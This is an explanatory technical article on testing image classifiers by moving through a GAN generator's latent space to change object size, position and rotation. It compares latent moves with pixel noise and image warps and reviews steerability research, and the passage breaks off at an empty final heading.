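# Testing image classifiers by moving through a generator's latent space: zoom, position and rotation

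## What a latent space is and why it can be used to test a classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and identifies the kind of thing it shows. A latent-space test checks whether the classifier stays correct when the object in the picture grows, moves sideways or turns. A second neural network, called an image generator, makes the test pictures by converting a list of random numbers into an image. Certain changes to those numbers change the object's size, position or pose. The method grew out of research from 2014 onwards into what these numbers control.

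### Classifiers and what they should ignore

A classifier computes a confidence score for each of its classes and predicts the class with the highest score. ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. Researchers normally test a classifier by counting its errors on labelled photographs held back from training, but these are limited in number and come from the same source as the training photographs. A new image has no recorded label to check the prediction against. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) call this the oracle problem in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. A program that always gave the correct label would solve it, but would also make the classifier unnecessary. Testers usually get round the problem by altering an image with a known label in a way that should not change the label.

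If a transformation doesn't change an image's label, it shouldn't change the classifier's output either. This is called invariance, and for a classifier f, an image x and a transformation t, it means f(t(x)) = f(x). Equivariance means that the output changes in the same way as the input, so f(t(x)) = t(f(x)). If the dog in a photograph moves to the left, a classifier should be invariant and still output "dog". An object detector, which draws a bounding box around the dog, should be equivariant and move the box to the left by the same distance.

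*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) expects a classifier to be invariant only to features that are irrelevant to its task, meaning that changing them never changes the true label. In the paper's example of a classifier that detects eyeglasses, removing the glasses should flip the output, but changing the eyebrows or the sunlight should not. Size, position and rotation are irrelevant in this sense to most everyday object classes, with exceptions such as a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down.

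### How a generator learns

Most latent-space tests use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014). A GAN has two networks, a generator G and a discriminator D. The generator takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training set. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes the discriminator as an ordinary classifier with two classes, real and fake.

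Training alternates between the two. In the first half of each round, the training program generates a batch of images, takes a batch of real ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights so that its output rises for the real images and falls for the generated ones. In the second half it draws new random numbers and adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator's output rises for the generated images. Written as one formula, the two networks pull in opposite directions on

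min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image and E is an average over many draws. Early in training the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the second term then gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same end point and a much stronger signal at the start. They also proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the optimum is reached only when the generated images have exactly the distribution of the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for everything.

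Real networks fall short of that. The 2014 paper describes one such failure, collapse, in which many different inputs give the same image. A collapsed generator is no use for testing because moving its input changes the image little or not at all.

The list z is the latent code, and the set of all codes the generator can take is its latent space. Each number in the code normally comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot, 2020) notes that, as a result, nearly every code has a length close to the square root of d when the number of dimensions d is large. For a code of 140 numbers, that length is about 12. The generator had little or no training on codes much longer than this.

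The training pictures have no labels for the object's size or position. If a direction in the latent space comes to control size, it does so because objects appear at different sizes in the photographs and the generator has to reproduce that variety. The generator is also a continuous function, so a small step in the code makes a small change in the picture. It is therefore plausible that moving a dog's code could make the dog gradually larger or smaller, though experiments are needed to show whether moving it in a straight line is enough.

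### BigGAN and StyleGAN

Most of this work uses one of two families of generator. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which generates images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a latent code and a class label. BigGAN turns the label into a list of numbers, the class embedding, which every block of layers shares. For images of 256 × 256 pixels, the latent code has 140 numbers, which BigGAN splits into seven chunks of 20. The first chunk goes into the network's first layer. Each later chunk joins the class embedding at one block, where a linear projection turns the two into a gain and a bias for each of the block's channels (a channel is a grid of values that records one kind of visual feature). This was meant to let the code act directly on features at several resolutions. A later version, BigGAN-deep, feeds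 the whole code to every block.

BigGAN is convenient for testing because it takes the class label as a separate input, so a tester can fix the label to "dog" and change only the code. There is some evidence that the label and the code control different features of the image. When Brock and colleagues held the code constant and moved the label gradually from one class to another, the pose often stayed the same. The separation is incomplete, however, because whether an image was greyscale depended on the code and the label together. Fixing the label therefore does not guarantee that the image still shows the class, and a test needs to check this separately.

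*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which takes no class label in its original form, so faces, cars and bedrooms each have a separate model. Its code z has 512 numbers, which an eight-layer mapping network converts into another 512 numbers, w, in a space called W. Every image starts from the same small learned grid. At each layer, a learned transformation of w produces a "style", which is a scale and a bias for every channel. The layer subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies the new scale and bias. This removes the previous scaling, so each style acts on one convolution (a filtering step over neighbouring grid cells) before the next style replaces it. StyleGAN also adds random noise at every layer for details such as the placing of individual hairs, so a tester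 who wants to change only one property has to hold the noise fixed.

The generator uses W to reduce entanglement, the tendency of one latent direction to change several properties at once. Codes drawn from a Gaussian must produce each combination of properties as often as it occurs in the training data. If the training set has no long-haired men, an example from Karras and colleagues, the generator has to bend the space of z so that no code produces one. A straight line through the bent space no longer changes one property at a time. W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can straighten it.

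Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, examined the individual style values, or style channels, of StyleGAN2, the next version, which has 9,088 of them when it generates images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. They scored each space for disentanglement, meaning how far each dimension captures at most one attribute, with 1 as the maximum. The original space of z scored 0.31, W scored 0.54 and the style channels scored 0.75. Chen and colleagues cite the last two figures as their reason for building a classifier test on style channels. The figures are weaker support for testing zoom, position and rotation, because they come from a model of faces that had been aligned and cropped beforehand, and from attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick.

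### Why early layers govern layout and later layers texture

Both generators start with a 4 × 4 grid of cells and enlarge it step by step. In a 1024 × 1024 pixel image, each initial cell corresponds to a patch 256 pixels wide, so a layer working at that scale can determine little more than the image's rough layout. Later layers have finer grids, but each of their convolutions mixes only neighbouring cells, so they mostly add detail to the existing layout.

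Karras and colleagues showed this by taking some of the styles from one generated face and the rest from another. Styles for the coarsest grids (4 × 4 and 8 × 8) carried over pose and face shape, while those from 64 × 64 upwards carried over little except colour and fine surface detail. In the bedroom model, the coarse styles controlled the camera viewpoint.

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, measured the effect in a 14-layer StyleGAN for indoor scenes. They changed the input to one group of layers at a time and used existing recognition networks to score how the picture changed. Layout depended on the first two layers, the choice of objects on the next four, attributes such as lighting on the next six, and colour on the last two. They also asked 20 people to pick the best layers for each kind of change, and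 95% of the choices for layout were in the first group. They defined layout as where two walls of a room meet relative to the centre of the image, which is closer to camera angle than to object position but is the same sort of property.

The hierarchy holds less well for fine details. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that coarse features in StyleGAN2 mainly control whether a fine detail is present, and have much less control over its exact position. When they averaged many images generated from codes close to a single code, fur that should have blurred stayed sharp, because it stuck to the same pixels while the animal moved. They traced the fault to the way the network resamples its grids, and redesigned it as StyleGAN3, in which detail moves with the surface it belongs to. In a shift test with an older generator, some of a cat's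 fur stays behind when the cat moves left, so an error by the classifier may be a response to this mismatch and have little to do with position.

### Truncation, FID and LPIPS

Truncation means keeping codes near the centre of the latent space, which gives more realistic but less varied images. BigGAN does this by redrawing any number in the code whose size exceeds a threshold. StyleGAN shrinks the distance between w and the average w by a constant factor.

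The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network. Lower scores are better, and both poor images and a lack of variety raise the score. Brock and colleagues use FID as an approximate measure but acknowledge that it has notable flaws.

LPIPS compares two images by taking a weighted difference between the features that a recognition network computes for each. The weights are fitted to human judgements of similarity.

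### From vector arithmetic to classifier tests

The 2014 GAN paper contained a small latent walk, a row of handwritten digits generated by moving in a straight line from one code to another. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, averaged the codes of a few images that shared a visual concept, then added and subtracted these averages, and the generated images changed accordingly. Codes from single images gave unstable results, but averages of three worked. They also made a "turn" vector from averaged samples of faces looking left and looking right. Gradually adding this vector to the codes of other faces turned those faces. It is the first latent direction for pose in the line of work described here.

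Directions for camera-like changes followed a few years later. In *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) looked for a direction vector w (unrelated to StyleGAN's w) such that G(z + αw) shows the same scene as G(z), zoomed or shifted by an amount that depends on the step size α. They learned these vectors without human labels, by matching G(z + αw) to edited copies of G(z). Straight paths through latent space worked about as well as curved ones. Plumerault and colleagues independently found directions for horizontal position, vertical position and scale in BigGAN, and mentioned rotation only as a possible extension.

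These papers sought a kind of equivariance in the generator, where a move in the latent code produces the corresponding change in the picture. A classifier test then checks for invariance, which means that the classifier's output stays the same when the picture changes this way.

Dunn and colleagues used generators to test classifiers in papers from 2020 and 2021. A conditional generator produces new images whose intended class the tester already knows, which avoids the shortage of labelled photographs. It can also vary features that pixel-level changes cannot. As one reason to expect this to work, they cite the finding that moving a generator's input in a straight line can change zoom, position and rotation. The evidence for rotation is weaker than this suggests, since Jahanian and colleagues reported that their rotation vector could not rotate a pizza. The method Dunn and colleagues used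 is also more elaborate than moving the input in a straight line. It searches for small changes to the values inside the generator's first six layers that make the classifier fail.

The straight-line version has five steps:

1. Generate: choose a class, draw a latent code z and produce the starting image.
2. Move: add the latent direction to the code in steps of increasing size, and produce an image at each step.
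3. Check: confirm that each image still shows the chosen class and looks realistic, and discard those that do not.
4. Classify: run the classifier on the images that remain.
5. Score: compare its outputs with the chosen class, and record how often it is wrong and the smallest shift at which it first goes wrong.

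## Choosing between pixel noise, image warps and latent moves

The five-step test alters images by moving a latent code. Two older methods need less computation. A pixel perturbation changes an image's pixel values one by one, and an image warp shifts, enlarges or rotates the finished image. All three assume that a small enough change leaves the original label correct. Each measures the size of a change differently, and this determines which classifier errors it can find.

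### The test-oracle problem in formal terms

Dunn and colleagues state the oracle problem with an imaginary function O, which gives the correct label of every image. A classifier f fails a test on an image x if f(x) ≠ O(x). The tester knows O only for images that already have labels, and needs two more functions to go beyond them:

- A perturbation function t(x, p) turns a labelled image x into a new image. The parameter p determines what changes and by how much.
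- A similarity constraint d(p) is either true or false. Whenever it is true, the new image must have the same correct label as the original, so O(t(x, p)) = O(x).

A failing test is any p for which d(p) is true and f(t(x, p)) ≠ O(x). The only label this condition needs is that of the original image, which the tester already has, so the tester can look for errors by searching over values of p.

A safe constraint is hard to choose because, in this definition, it depends on p alone, so one limit has to hold for every image in the test. Rotating a photograph of an orange by up to 90 degrees is harmless, but a 90-degree rotation turns the letter N into a Z. Testers usually set the limit by judgement and then assume that the altered images keep their labels. Software engineers call this kind of expectation a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a change in a program's input should affect its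 output. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a testing tool built on such relations. Each perturbation has severity levels, for example from 0 to 5, and a model's score is the share of altered images that it still labels correctly.

For pixel noise, p is a grid of numbers the size of the image, and the new image is x + p. The constraint is a cap on the size of p, measured by either L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or L∞ distance (the largest change to any single value). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual caps for ImageNet are 3 for L2 and 16/255 for L∞, according to Dunn and colleagues. The test checks whether the classifier is invariant to faint noise of any pattern.

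For an image warp, p is a few numbers, such as an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, and the constraint limits each to a range. The test checks whether moving, turning or enlarging the whole picture within its frame changes the classifier's prediction.

For a latent move, the starting image is G(z), p is the step size α, and the new image is G(z + αw), where w is the latent direction. The constraint is a limit on α. The test checks invariance to a change in the object itself, while the generator redraws the rest of the scene to fit. Even the starting image has no human label, so this method needs one more assumption than the others, namely that the class given to the generator is the correct label.

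### A moved object is a large pixel change

An example shows why pixel noise cannot test for position. If a white square of 20 × 20 pixels moves 20 pixels to the right in a black image of 224 × 224 pixels, the 400 pixels it leaves turn from white to black, and the 400 it enters turn from black to white. Each pixel has three colour channels, so 2,400 values change by 1. The L2 distance is √2,400, or about 49, and the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

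The usual L2 cap is 3, about a sixteenth of this. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, alters each by 3/√150,528, or about 0.008. That is about 2 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change of the same size concentrated in one place could turn only three black pixels white. Even moving the square by one pixel exceeds the cap, because it changes 40 pixels and produces a distance of about 11.

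Raising the cap to 49 would not help, because it would admit the moved square along with many images whose label is no longer correct. Dunn and colleagues cite a pixel change with an L2 size of 22 that completely alters an image's true class. L2 distance is also a poor measure of movement, because once the old and new squares no longer overlap, it stays at 49 however far the square moves.

Photographs have less contrast than a white square on black, but they also have textured backgrounds that change when an object moves. Dunn and colleagues altered 1,000 generated images through the generator until a classifier failed, then computed the pixel distance between each original and its altered version. Every pair was well beyond the usual L2 and L∞ caps. Many of the L∞ distances were close to 1, because at least one pixel had usually changed completely. The same visible change has a larger L2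 distance in a larger image, so the images' 512-pixel width may account for part of the L2 gap. Resolution doesn't affect the L∞ distance in this way.

### Moving an object follows a curved path

The mismatch is in the path an image takes as well as in the size of the change. An image with 150,528 values is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and changing the image gradually traces a path through that space. Plumerault and colleagues compared these paths using sequences of pictures in which a white shape on a dark background gradually shifted, turned or grew. They plotted each sequence along the two directions in which its images varied most, and all three paths were curved. A change in brightness follows a straight line, because every value changes in proportion.

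Changing pixels in a straight line from the first image of a sequence to the last blends the two images, so an object fades out in one place and in at another. In the example of the white square, the halfway image has two grey squares, one at each end, where a real movement would have one white square in the middle. Every image between the first and last has the wrong content.

This also defeats the usual search for pixel perturbations, which follows the gradient in small steps. Plumerault and colleagues give the example of an ideal generator that draws a small white circle at any position. If the circle is to the left of its target and the two do not overlap, moving it slightly to the right brings it closer but leaves the squared pixel difference unchanged, so the gradient is zero. They found that for large shifts the straight line to the target is almost perpendicular to the set of natural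 images. Rotation has the same problem, and scaling has a milder form of it.

Warps avoid the problem by calculating where each pixel should go. Latent moves avoid it because the generator is nonlinear, so a straight path through the latent space can become a curved path through pixel space. A tester still has to measure whether a particular latent direction produces the right curve.

### Whether the methods find different faults

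Two test images can differ greatly in their pixel values and still be misclassified because of the same weakness in a classifier. Dunn and colleagues investigated this with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on worst-case perturbed images to make it resist them. If the same weakness caused errors on both pixel noise and generator-made changes, a classifier trained to resist pixel noise should also do better on generator-made changes.

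Dunn and colleagues produced both kinds of test against EfficientNet-B4, then one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. They gave the images it misclassified to two classifiers that other researchers had trained against pixel noise. Both used ResNet-50, an older and widely used design. They were only partly resistant, as one withstood 35% of attacks at an L2 cap of 3 and the other withstood 31% at an L∞ cap of 4/255. Dunn and colleagues then gave the same two classifiers a second set of tests, made against an ordinary ResNet-50.

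| Tests made against | Kind of test | Correct, L2-trained ResNet-50 | Correct, L∞-trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Pixel noise | 56% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Generator-made | 27% | 24% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Pixel noise | 36% | 32% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Generator-made | 25% | 22% |

The EfficientNet results suggest that the two kinds of test find different faults. Some of the gap could come from bad labels, since in the group's earlier experiments people judged that only about 80% of such generator-made tests kept their class. If the classifiers got all the remaining 20% wrong, their scores on the valid tests would be about 34% and 30%, still far below 56% and 53%. The ResNet-50 results are much less clear, because the same correction raises the generator-made scores to about 31% and 28% and almost closes the gap. Dunn and colleagues think pixel tests carried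 over more easily here because the classifiers shared an architecture.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence for latent walks, because the tests altered the generator's inner layers as well as its input. Dunn and colleagues state that changing only the input can vary far fewer kinds of feature. Their result supports the claim that pixel tests miss some faults, but it does not show how many of those faults a straight walk for size or position would catch.

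### What image warps do well

More direct evidence about position and rotation comes from warps. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each image about its centre by an angle θ and then shifted it by δu and δv pixels. A pixel at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

An image warp usually maps pixels to positions between the points of the pixel grid, so the program interpolates between neighbouring values. The tester knows exactly how far the picture has moved and turned, and the calculation takes almost no time. The method works on any labelled photograph, without a generator that must first produce the object convincingly.

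Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 76% accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs and 63% accurate after a random rotation and shift. They then tried 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all, and counted a photograph as correct only if the classifier was right every time. Accuracy fell to 31%, compared with 60% for shifts alone and 45% for rotations alone.

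The search method made a large difference. Following the gradient found few of the errors and left accuracy at 63%, while taking the worst of ten random tries lowered it to 48%. The classifier's error rises and falls many times as the angle and shift change, so a gradient search gets stuck on a low peak. The angles that fooled the classifier also fell into separate ranges, so a classifier can fail at one angle, recover at a larger one and fail again at one larger still. Trying every combination of angle and shift is practical because there are so few numbers to vary, and the same is true of a latent walk with a single step size.

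Training against pixel noise gave little protection against rotations and shifts. On handwritten digits, the worst cases reduced an ordinary network to 26% accuracy and one trained against pixel noise to 1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ordinary network fell to 3% and the noise-trained one to 6%. These results agree with the EfficientNet half of Dunn and colleagues' experiment, but don't share its uncertainty about generated images and their labels.

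A classifier can also pass one warp test and fail another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a design change that makes a network much more tolerant of shifts. The change did not significantly help with rotation or scaling, and under rotation the unmodified network was more stable than one of the modified versions. Zoom, position and rotation therefore need separate tests. They may also need joint tests, since two changes that are harmless alone can cause an error together. Three changes with six levels each give 216 combinations. Arif and colleagues run only the 91 that involve at most two changes and train a second model to predict the results of the others, with an overall error below 7 percentage points.

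Newer classifiers still have these weaknesses, though small shifts change their predictions less often. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with shifts of one pixel. At least one shift changed the predicted class for about 14% of photographs with a ResNet-50, and for about 7% with DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. When they allowed shifts of nine pixels, the figure for DINOv2 rose to 16%.

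Larger rotations remain a serious problem for image encoders. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares several encoders' features before and after an image is rotated. In every encoder, the features stay similar up to about 30 degrees and then become less alike. A test that stops at 30 degrees would miss the angles at which the features change most.

Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, used a benchmark that pastes rotated ImageNet objects onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 identified 48% of the objects and a vision transformer 39%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can cause errors by themselves, so rotation doesn't explain all of the errors, but it explains a good part of them. When the researchers searched for the angle at which each picture most resembled the training images and turned it to that angle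 before classifying it, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 61%.

### Borders, backgrounds and hidden sides

A warp cannot supply what lies outside the photograph. Shifting the picture to the right leaves an empty strip on the left, and rotating it leaves empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues filled these areas with black. A classifier might then fail because part of the object is missing or because its training images had no such border, and neither failure would show that the classifier has a problem with position.

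To check whether lost content caused the errors, they placed every photograph on a larger black canvas, so that no warp could cut anything off, and trained new classifiers on these padded images. ImageNet accuracy still fell from 74% to 15% under the full search, so missing content cannot explain the errors. But the border does matter, since accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a classifier with black fill and tested it with mirrored fill, or the reverse.

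Masking or cropping the image can reduce the problem. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) applies a circular black mask to every image, so the surround looks the same at any angle. For shifts, Shifman and Weiss moved a 224 × 224 pixel crop window within a 256 × 256 pixel photograph. New scenery enters on one side as old scenery leaves on the other, much as it does when a camera turns slightly. This removes the border, but the window can move only 32 pixels along each axis, and the object has to stay fully in view.

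The type of shift can change the result, even when two types look the same to a person. Some networks are designed to guarantee the same output when the image wraps round, with the columns that leave on the right coming back on the left. But Shifman and Weiss found that shifting the window by one pixel could still substantially change the internal features of one such network for about one photograph in ten.

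Warps are also limited because they treat the photograph as a flat sheet, and no choice of border changes this. Shifting a picture of a dog moves the grass too, so the dog stays in the same place relative to its surroundings. Enlarging the picture enlarges the background, and rotating it tilts the horizon. None of these warps can turn a car to show its other side, because the photograph has no pixels for that side.

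Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction mathematically in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. A flat rotation is invertible, because turning the picture back recovers the original, while a change of viewpoint is not, because it hides some surfaces and reveals others. They tested a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on views of three-dimensional objects. They ranked the views by how much probability the model gave to the correct class, and accuracy on the most difficult ones was only 12%. This is a worst case, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on a typical view, but a tester using only warps would not have produced these images.

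A latent move can in principle add image content that a warp cannot. The generator fills in new grass where the dog used to be, and can show the far side of a car if its training photographs showed cars from many angles. However, it is limited to what those photographs contained. Plumerault and colleagues do not expect a generator to place an object where no training picture had one. Photographers also mostly keep their subjects upright, a habit that Singhal and colleagues call photographer's bias, so the training photographs include few sideways dogs. Warps are therefore better suited to flat rotation, because they can turn an image to any angle.

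The background can also change unintentionally. Plumerault and colleagues found that the latent direction for vertical position relied more on one of the later parts of the code than the directions for horizontal position and size did. They suspect this is because a picture with a horizon cannot move up or down without its background changing. If a classifier makes an error on such a walk, the new background could be the cause.

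For zoom, position and flat rotation, it makes sense to start with warps on labelled photographs, because the warps are exact and the labels are more reliable. Latent moves are worth the extra work when the object has to move relative to its background or turn in depth, or when labelled photographs are scarce.

| Method | What it tests | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
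| Pixel noise | Invariance to faint changes in pixel values | Label is safe under a tight cap; works on real photographs; gradient search is effective | Cannot move, enlarge or turn an object |
| Image warp | Invariance to shifting, enlarging or rotating the whole picture | Exact amount in pixels or degrees; very cheap; works on real photographs; allows a full search | Leaves borders or cuts content off; background moves with the object; cannot show a hidden side |
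| Latent move | Invariance to the object's size, position or pose within a scene | No empty borders; redraws the background; may show a new side; supplies fresh images without limit | Label and amount of movement need checking; other properties may change; limited to variation in the training photographs |

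## Finding a direction by matching edited images

Training a generator does not reveal which image property each latent direction changes. A tester could measure the object's position in thousands of generated images and fit a direction to the measurements, but Plumerault and colleagues argue that it is easier to change a property of an image than to measure it. For example, a few lines of code can shift any picture 20 pixels to the right.

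Two methods build on this by warping a generated image with an ordinary editing operation and treating the result as a target for the generator to reproduce from a different code. Jahanian and colleagues adjust a single vector until adding it to a code brings the generated image as close as possible to the target. Plumerault and colleagues search for the code of each edited image, then fit a direction to those codes. Their method takes more work but also gives a formula for how far the object should move.

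### Learning the vector directly

Jahanian and colleagues choose the vector w that minimises an average error:

w* = arg min over w: E[ L( G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α) ) ]

Here edit(G(z), α) is the generated image after an edit of size α, L measures how much two images differ, and E is an average over random codes and step sizes. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a code z and a step size α at random, and generate G(z).
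2. Edit G(z) by the amount α to make the target.
3. Generate G(z + αw) with the current w.
4. Compute L between the two images and adjust w to reduce it.

Training adjusts only w, which is as long as the latent code, and leaves the generator's weights fixed. Jahanian and colleagues used 20,000 codes and took L2 distance as L, though LPIPS gave similar results. In *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020) timed the procedure at 40 minutes per direction on a BigGAN that generates images 512 pixels wide.

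The edits and their training ranges were as follows.

| Edit | How the program makes the target | Range in training | Step size α in the latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Moves the picture horizontally or vertically | Up to half the width or height, in either direction | Shift in pixels, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1 |
| Zoom | Enlarges the central part, or shrinks the whole picture | Factor of 0.25 (four times larger) to 4 (four times smaller) | Logarithm of the factor |
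| Flat rotation | Turns the picture within its plane | −45 to 45 degrees | Angle divided by 45 |
| 3D rotation | Applies a perspective distortion | −45 to 45 degrees | Angle divided by 45 |

The logarithm makes zooming in and zooming out symmetrical. On the raw scale, an unchanged picture has a factor of 1, enlargements lie between 0.25 and 1, and reductions lie between 1 and 4. In a latent step, zero must mean "no change" and opposite signs must produce opposite effects. The logarithm meets both requirements, since log 1 = 0, log 0.25 = −1.39 and log 4 = 1.39. It also turns multiplication into addition, so two latent steps of log 2, which each shrink the picture by half, add up to one step of log 4, which shrinks it to a quarter.

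Jahanian and colleagues mask out the parts of the frame that an edit leaves empty and compute the loss only on the remaining pixels. Without the mask, w would be trained to reproduce a black border. With it, the generator can fill the empty parts freely. When they moved a daisy down, the generator added sky above it, and when they moved it up, the generator added grass below. The drawback is that large edits leave less of the target to compare. A shift of half the width, for example, leaves only half.

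The edit for 3D rotation squeezes one side of the flat image and stretches the other, as if the picture were a poster turning away from the viewer. The resulting target image roughly imitates a turn, but it never shows the far side of a car, and the learned direction fell short of the intended rotation.

In *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2020) used a rough solid instead of the billboard. They wrapped a generated image around an ellipsoid, rendered it from new viewpoints, and trained a network to find StyleGAN2 codes that reproduced these renderings. The renderings were distorted, but the images generated from the codes looked natural and kept the new viewpoints. The team then used these images to refine the ellipsoid's shape, and ran the cycle four times. The method worked for faces, cars and buildings, where a convex solid is a reasonable first guess. It is a better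 starting point than the billboard for a test that needs objects to turn in depth.

Jahanian and colleagues learned one vector for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a tester can train once and apply it to every class. However, a given step changes some classes much more than others, mostly because some vary more in the training photographs. *PolyGandr* (2026), which presents a tool for steering generators, treats straight latent moves in general as a fast approximation, since a direction that is meaningful around one code may not be meaningful elsewhere.

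Vectors can also be added together. Jahanian and colleagues show walks that zoom and shift at once, some using vectors trained jointly and others using vectors trained separately and then combined. Such walks can test a classifier on both changes together.

Because the edits move the background along with the object, the loss is lower for a direction that acts like a camera movement. An object that slides across a fixed lawn would produce a higher loss than one that moves with the lawn. A tester who wants the object to move relative to its surroundings therefore needs the generator's output to differ from the edited target image, and has to check that it does.

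### Why the direction does not depend on the code

Jahanian and colleagues give a short proof that replacing w with a neural network F gains nothing. F takes the code z and outputs a direction, so the new image is G(z + αF(z)) and a dog's code could move in a different direction from a car's.

The proof starts from the fact that edits add up. Shifting a picture by 5 pixels twice is the same as shifting it by 10 pixels once:

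edit(G(z), 2α) = edit(edit(G(z), α), α).

Two latent steps of size α, each using the direction at the current code, give

z₁ = z + αF(z), then z₂ = z₁ + αF(z₁).

One step of size 2α from the same start gives z + 2αF(z). Training uses step sizes of every length, so both routes have to match the same target, and the two end points should be equal:

z + 2αF(z) = z + αF(z) + αF(z₁).

Subtracting z + αF(z) from both sides leaves αF(z) = αF(z₁), so F(z) = F(z₁), meaning the direction is the same before and after the step. Jahanian and colleagues conclude that F does not depend on its input and that the network has learned a straight walk.

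The algebra shows only that each path is straight. It compares two codes on the same path, so paths from different starting codes could still point in different directions. Suppose F depends only on the code's last number and never changes that number. Then F(z) = F(z₁) holds everywhere, although codes with different last numbers move in different directions. The proof also assumes that two codes with the same image are the same code, and that training reaches its target exactly. Using one shared vector for every class is therefore a practical choice that needs experimental justification.

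### Walks that curve

Jahanian and colleagues fixed the step length to get a path that can bend. They trained a two-layer network, NN, so that one step, f(z) = z + NN(z), makes a small edit of size ε, and they applied f repeatedly for larger edits. The loss compares G(f(f(…f(z)))), with n applications of f, to the original image after an edit of size nε. Four or five steps covered the same range as the straight walk. They rescaled the code after each step to control its length, and trained separate networks for the two directions of each edit.

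The curved walk matched the edited targets more closely than the straight one, which undershot them. But the straight walk's images looked more realistic, and FID (lower is better) rose less along it. Jahanian and colleagues suggest that a straight line prevents training from reaching codes that match the target more closely but give poor images.

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that the curved walks tended to change the brightness as well. Over long distances, all starting codes of a class also led to the same distorted image. Past a certain point, such a walk is useless for testing because the classifier keeps getting the same bad image.

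That result applies to only one design, and a later one did better. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, object that earlier work offered no reliable evidence on whether curved paths are necessary. They point out that a single vector can fail if the codes with a property and those without it form irregular clusters, because a shift that moves some codes from one cluster into the other will move others past it. They trained a small network to give the direction to move at every point of StyleGAN2's space W, and compared it with a constant direction trained on the same loss. The loss came from a network that recognises attributes, and they used no edited images.

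On two sets of rendered scenes in which every property of every image is known, the straight paths either failed for some codes or changed other properties more than the curved paths did. People who compared the edits also preferred the curved version, by 10 percentage points for changing the intended attribute in faces and by 48 points in outdoor landscapes.

These results weaken the general claim that straight walks are good enough, but they provide less evidence about zoom and position. One of the two sets of rendered scenes included camera height as a property. For the other set, Khrulkov and colleagues trained no walks for the two position properties because these had too many possible values. The landscape edits were changes such as adding lush vegetation, which requires new content across the whole picture. For moderate zooms and shifts in BigGAN, a straight walk is still the sensible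 first choice.

### Training the generator together with the direction

A fixed generator limits what any vector can do. Where the tester can train a generator from scratch, Jahanian and colleagues offer a way to build the direction into it. They minimise the sum of two losses over both the generator's weights and w:

G*, w* = arg min over G, w: (L_edit + L_GAN).

L_edit is the L2 error between G(z + αw) and the edited image, as before. L_GAN is a GAN loss in which the discriminator compares moved images G(z + αw) with edited training photographs. The edited photographs cover more positions, sizes and angles than the original set, and L_edit encourages the generator to arrange these along straight lines in latent space.

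An experiment on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, compared three versions of the same generator. In the first, the generator was trained normally and the direction w was learned afterwards. Its digits became patchy as the step size increased, and some turned into other digits. In the second, edited digits were added to the generator's training set, which lowered the error and kept the digits intact. Training the generator and w together gave the lowest error.

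None of the three versions produced realistic changes on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and joint training did worst. Jahanian and colleagues think that each generator and dataset may need a different method. The evidence therefore supports joint training only for simple images on plain backgrounds, where a warp would usually make the same change with less effort.

### Recovering the codes of shifted images

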